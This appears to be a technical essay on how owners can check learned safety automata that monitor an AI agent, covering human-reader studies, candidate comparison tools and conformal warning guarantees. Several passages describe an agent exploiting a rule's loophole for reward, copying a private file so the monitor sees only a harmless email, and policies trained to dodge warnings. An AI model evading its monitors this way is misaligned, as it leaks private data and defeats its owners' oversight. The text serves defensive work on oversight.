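Since an automaton is a small diagram, the owners could check it by reading it. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (2016) gives several reasons why automata are interpretable: they have a simple graphical form, a person can follow the computation by hand one symbol at a time, and users can generate example traces from them or query them with formal tools. These are advantages, but they are not evidence that readers notice mistakes.

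The closest evidence about readers concerns rules in temporal logic. In the capture-the-flag study by Siu and colleagues, people who judged such rules were right only 45% of the time. Unfamiliar notation doesn't seem to explain this, because accuracy did not differ significantly between rules shown as formulas, indented English text and decision trees, although participants tended to prefer the English. Rule length, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made no significant difference either. Familiarity with formal methods helped only weakly (a rank correlation of 0.28). Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

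In *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), a follow-up study, Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues tested whether working through examples would help. Each of the 55 participants judged ten rules for a robot on a grid, deciding whether every path that obeyed the rule would win. A path won if the robot reached its goal within 30 steps and never came within one square of a stationary opponent. One group only had to answer. The other two first had to draw paths that obeyed the rule, with three winning paths required to call it valid or one losing path to call it invalid. In one of these two groups, a program checked whether each path obeyed the rule.

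| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing but did not differ significantly from one another, even though drawing paths took about twice as long. The figures exclude eight people who had given up on the task.

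The drawings help explain why the exercise didn't work. Without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the rule they were supposed to obey. When a rule was flawed, wrong answers were more likely to come with properly drawn paths. That makes sense, since someone can find three winning paths without finding the losing one. One participant used a better strategy, imagining that the robot "was trying to get tagged". The researchers suggest training people to look for such edge cases, or having a program find and display them.

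It is unclear how far this applies to safety automata. The participants had to combine each rule with a map and judge whether the robot would reach its goal as well as stay safe, and the rules in the follow-up had 43 to 97 symbols. The office automaton has only six transitions outside the violated state, so the owners can go through them one by one. For example, they can see at once whether a second private read cancels the first while an approval is outstanding. An automaton with 20 live states and ten symbols has 200 such transitions. Its states also have no names, so the reader has to work out what each one stands for before judging any of them. Studies of people checking automata are hard to find, so the size at which reading stops working is unknown.

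Work on robot control offers some more favourable evidence. In the user study of *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people found decision trees, and the same trees written out as text, easier to simulate and quicker to validate than neural networks. But a neural network is a low standard for readability. Simulating a model also means working out its output for a given input, which is a different skill from finding an input on which it goes wrong.

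Tools that let people search an agent's behaviour may not solve the problem either. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tested such an interface. Most participants said they learned to use it quickly, but some did not understand how to put constraints on the agent's trace and usually ignored them.

### Comparing candidates on a single trace

A program can find traces on which several automata disagree, so that people only have to judge those traces instead of finding the flaw in one automaton. After their first study, Siu and colleagues similarly recommended showing people several rules and asking which is right, because people tend to approve a rule when it is the only one shown.

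Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, built and tested a tool of this kind, called PICK. A language model or another source supplies about four candidate expressions for a written description. PICK computes two examples that distinguish the candidates, and the user accepts or rejects each one. PICK discards a candidate once two of the user's answers contradict it, and repeats the process until one candidate is left with enough support or none is left. PICK works for any formal language in which a program can compute the difference between two expressions and draw examples from it. DFAs meet this condition, although the tests used other languages.

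In two of the experiments, 50 people in each group had to identify the right regular expression (a text pattern) or access-control policy. The first group read the candidates and chose one. The others judged examples, with or without the candidates on screen.

| Problem | Read the candidates | Judged examples, candidates visible | Judged examples, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60% | 72% |
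| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Accounting policy | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading policy | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Technology policy | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Judging examples gave better results on all seven problems, and the improvement was statistically significant in at least one of the two groups for five of them. On the first problem, 19 of the 50 readers chose an expression that works only for words of even length, an error that a single example would have exposed.

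The dates problem is especially relevant because none of its candidates was correct. Of the 50 people who read the list, 32 chose a candidate anyway. Most of those who judged examples rejected every candidate. A list of automata learned from noisy labels may also leave out the intended rule, and it is better for the owners to discover this than to choose the least bad candidate.

In a third experiment, 50 people who were not assumed to know temporal logic judged examples for three problems from the studies by Greenman and colleagues. They reached the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for two groups trained in the logic. The comparison somewhat favours the first group, because the trained groups had to write the formula themselves, while the tool's list always contained the right one.

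Even with examples, 16% to 42% of people got each regular expression or policy wrong. Prasad and colleagues originally eliminated a candidate after one disagreement, but too many participants then eliminated every candidate, so PICK requires two disagreements. Participants also judged the examples against a written description, which owners who have never settled the details of their rule don't have.

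#### The office rules

The noisy office sample had *s*, *r*, *ras* and *rrs* marked safe, and *rs* and *rrrrs* marked unsafe. Ignoring one label left two kinds of three-state rule, the intended one and one with a loophole that lets a second private read cancel the first.

A program finds the shortest trace that separates the two rules by running both automata side by side and exploring the pairs of states breadth-first until it reaches a pair in which only one automaton has rejected.

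| Trace | State under the intended rule | State if a second read cancels the first |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | clear | clear |
| *r* | pending | pending |
| *rr* | pending | clear |
| *rrs* | violated | clear |

The two automata give the same verdict on every trace of one or two events, so *rrs* is the shortest trace that separates them. In general, two different automata with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states give different verdicts on some trace of at most $n_1 + n_2 - 2$ events, which is four events for two three-state automata. Reviewers can therefore judge a few short traces instead of recordings with hundreds of events, where a violation is much easier to overlook.

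In this case, the sample already contains a wrong label for *rrs*. The same annotator might give the same answer again, so the question should go to the owners or to someone they trust to know the rule. They should see a concrete situation in which the agent opens one private file, then another, and then emails a client, with no approval at any point. If they call this unsafe, their answer rules out every automaton in which the second read cancels the first.

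That still leaves twelve three-state automata, which differ in transitions that the sample hardly covers. Three more judgements identify the intended rule:

- *rr* is safe, so a second private read is not itself a violation (six automata left).
- *ss* is safe, so sending one message does not forbid the next (three left).
- *as* is safe, so an approval that nobody needed does no harm (one left).

So a few well-chosen judgements can do more than many additional labels on ordinary recordings. If a program can choose traces that divide the remaining candidates roughly in half, ten correct answers are enough to choose among 1,000. But a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time will get all four answers in the office example right only 66% of the time. Taking the majority answer of three such reviewers, working independently, on each question raises this to 89%.

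*Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* studies when a set of labelled examples leaves only one possible formula. Learning theorists call such a set a teaching set. Whether a set qualifies depends on which alternatives are allowed. The office labels and the four judgements leave only one safety automaton with three states, but Ben's four-state rule also fits them. If the program also considers automata with one extra state, it can find *ars*, in which the agent obtains approval, reads a private file and then sends a message, which the intended rule forbids and Ben's allows. The list of candidates should therefore include automata slightly larger than the smallest, and ones that contradict slightly more labels than the best.

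Different learning methods can also supply candidate automata. Lauffer and colleagues learned a set of small automata from demonstrations of a grid task, and the set captured the task exactly. Earlier researchers had learned a single automaton for the same task, but it permitted a visit to a square that the task forbids at that point. A program comparing the two results could have found that visit without knowing which result was right.

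### New tasks and policies that use the gaps

A new task may require the agent to do things that were rare in the labelled recordings. If no kind of trace becomes more than $c$ times as common, an automaton that was wrong on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the recordings is wrong on at most $c\,\varepsilon$ of the traces in the new task. But a policy that learns or plans under the rule can make $c$ very large. If the loophole appeared in one recording in 200 and the new policy uses it every time, $c$ is 200 and the bound is 100%.

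An agent can exploit errors in the rule without intending to cheat. In the method of Manganaris and colleagues, for example, the agent chooses by reward alone among the actions that pass the safety threshold, including any that the rule wrongly permits.

In the report-delivery task, suppose the learned rule has the loophole and the agent has read a private file without approval. Asking for approval takes ten steps, and reading a second private file takes one. If delivery earns a reward of 1 and the agent discounts rewards by 1% per step, asking for approval is worth 0.90 and the second read is worth 0.99, so the agent will read the second file.

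Manganaris and colleagues took their automata from given specifications, so their experiments test how well an agent obeys a rule and don't show what happens when the rule is wrong. The noise tests by Low and colleagues come closer to showing this, but their results varied too much between training runs to tell whether the Hopper robot exceeded its cost limit by exploiting an error in the learned constraint.

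Owners can test the candidate automata by running the planner under each one and checking the resulting plan against the others. If the best plan under one candidate violates another, they give that plan to the reviewers. In the delivery task, this again produces *rrs*, because no symbol represents writing the draft. The check finds only the disagreements that a planner would act on in that task, so owners have to repeat it for every new task and whenever the rewards change.

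A related method, from *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), learns an unknown constraint from demonstrations by experts who obey it. The method learns a model of how the environment responds, then uses it to generate similar behaviour that would have earned more reward. If the experts are good at the task but never behave that way, the constraint probably forbids it, so the method treats such behaviour as examples of violations. In simulated robot tasks, the learned constraints led to safer behaviour than those from earlier methods that also learn from a fixed dataset.

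In the office, one could similarly look for shortcuts that experienced staff never take. If reading a second file would let people skip a ten-minute wait and nobody ever does it, that is a reason to doubt that the rule allows it. This inference assumes that people would take a permitted shortcut, but they may not have thought of it. The constraints in Zhang and colleagues' paper also depend only on the current state and action, so a rule about earlier events would require adding a record of them to the state.

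### Violations that the symbols don't show

All of these checks compare automata over the same symbols, so they can't reveal a mistake in the event abstraction. Suppose the abstraction records *r* whenever the agent opens a file in the private folder. The agent copies a salary table to a public folder under another name, opens the copy and emails it to a client. If copying has no symbol, the trace is just *s*, for the email. Every automaton that allows an ordinary message, including the intended one, accepts this trace.

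The labelled recordings may contain no copying, since staff had no reason to do it. An agent that loses time whenever it opens a private file directly has a reason to copy, so training under the rule can make this gap matter even if the automaton is perfect. A new task can also bring new tools. An agent with access to a calendar can put a line from the salary table in an invitation to someone outside the company, and the old abstraction has no symbol for that.

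To test the abstraction, reviewers have to see raw recordings. The team can group recordings that have the same trace, choose those within each group that look most different, and ask for separate verdicts. Suppose reviewers judge $s_w$ recordings with trace $w$ safe and $u_w$ unsafe. Any automaton over these symbols must give all of them the same verdict, so it disagrees with the reviewers on at least

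$$\sum_w \min(s_w, u_w)$$

recordings. If the reviewers are right, only a better abstraction will reduce this number.

For the copied file, the abstraction could record *r* whenever the agent opens anything derived from a private file, but the system would then have to track where each file's contents came from. A simpler but stricter solution is to give copying its own symbol and forbid it after a private read, which would also block harmless copies. The cautious choice for a tool that didn't exist when people labelled the recordings is to block it until somebody decides which symbol its actions should produce.

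### A guaranteed miss rate from sparse feedback

Another approach guarantees how many violations a warning system will catch, without finding the exact rule. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) show a person a robot's runs. The person stops each run that becomes unsafe, and the state at which it stops is an error state. The system then gives a warning whenever the distance from a new state to the nearest known error state is below a threshold.

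The guarantee comes from a simple fact about ranks. If $N$ past error states and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, then the next one's score is equally likely to have any rank among the $N+1$. It is therefore among the $k$ lowest with probability at least $k/(N+1)$. To catch a share $1-\varepsilon$ of future errors, the method uses

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil .$$

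With 25 error states and $\varepsilon = 10\%$, $k$ is 24. The lowest miss rate that 25 error states can guarantee is $1/26$, or 3.8%. Guaranteeing 1% requires 99 error states, fewer than the 299 violations in the held-out test above, because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over all the sets of error states that the team might have collected, while the held-out test gives 95% confidence about one particular automaton.

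The method assumes nothing about the form of the rule, whereas the Occam guarantees require the intended rule to be among the candidates. Any measure of distance gives a valid miss rate. Feldman and colleagues used the method to predict from camera images when a quadcopter would fail to fly through a gate. They also used it to make a flight controller more cautious, and tested it in 30 flights across six navigation tasks.

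The guarantee does not limit false alarms, however. A system that always gives a warning misses nothing. To adapt the method to traces, which Feldman and colleagues did not do, we could score each trace by the number of events one would have to insert, delete or change before the automaton with the loophole rejects it. The missed violation *rrs* has a score of 1, because deleting one *r* gives *rs*, which the automaton rejects. If the threshold is high enough to catch *rrs*, the system also gives a warning for *s*, because inserting an *r* gives *rs* again. In fact, the system has a very low miss rate but gives a warning for every trace that contains a message.

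Its other assumptions are just as important for reuse:

- Future runs come from the same policy and the same distribution of starting situations as the labelled ones.
- The set of unsafe states doesn't change over time. For a rule about the past, the state would have to include the relevant history.
- The person stops every unsafe run at the moment it first becomes unsafe.

The last assumption makes the human labels correct by definition. If the person never recognises a kind of violation, the error states don't include it and the guarantee doesn't cover it. The person may also stop runs early, for example when a crash looks imminent, and the system then learns the same degree of caution.

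The first assumption fails as soon as the team moves the system to a new task or trains a policy to avoid its warnings. The new policy will make different errors, perhaps the ones the warnings don't cover. To restore the guarantee, the team has to show people runs of the new policy and recalibrate the threshold.
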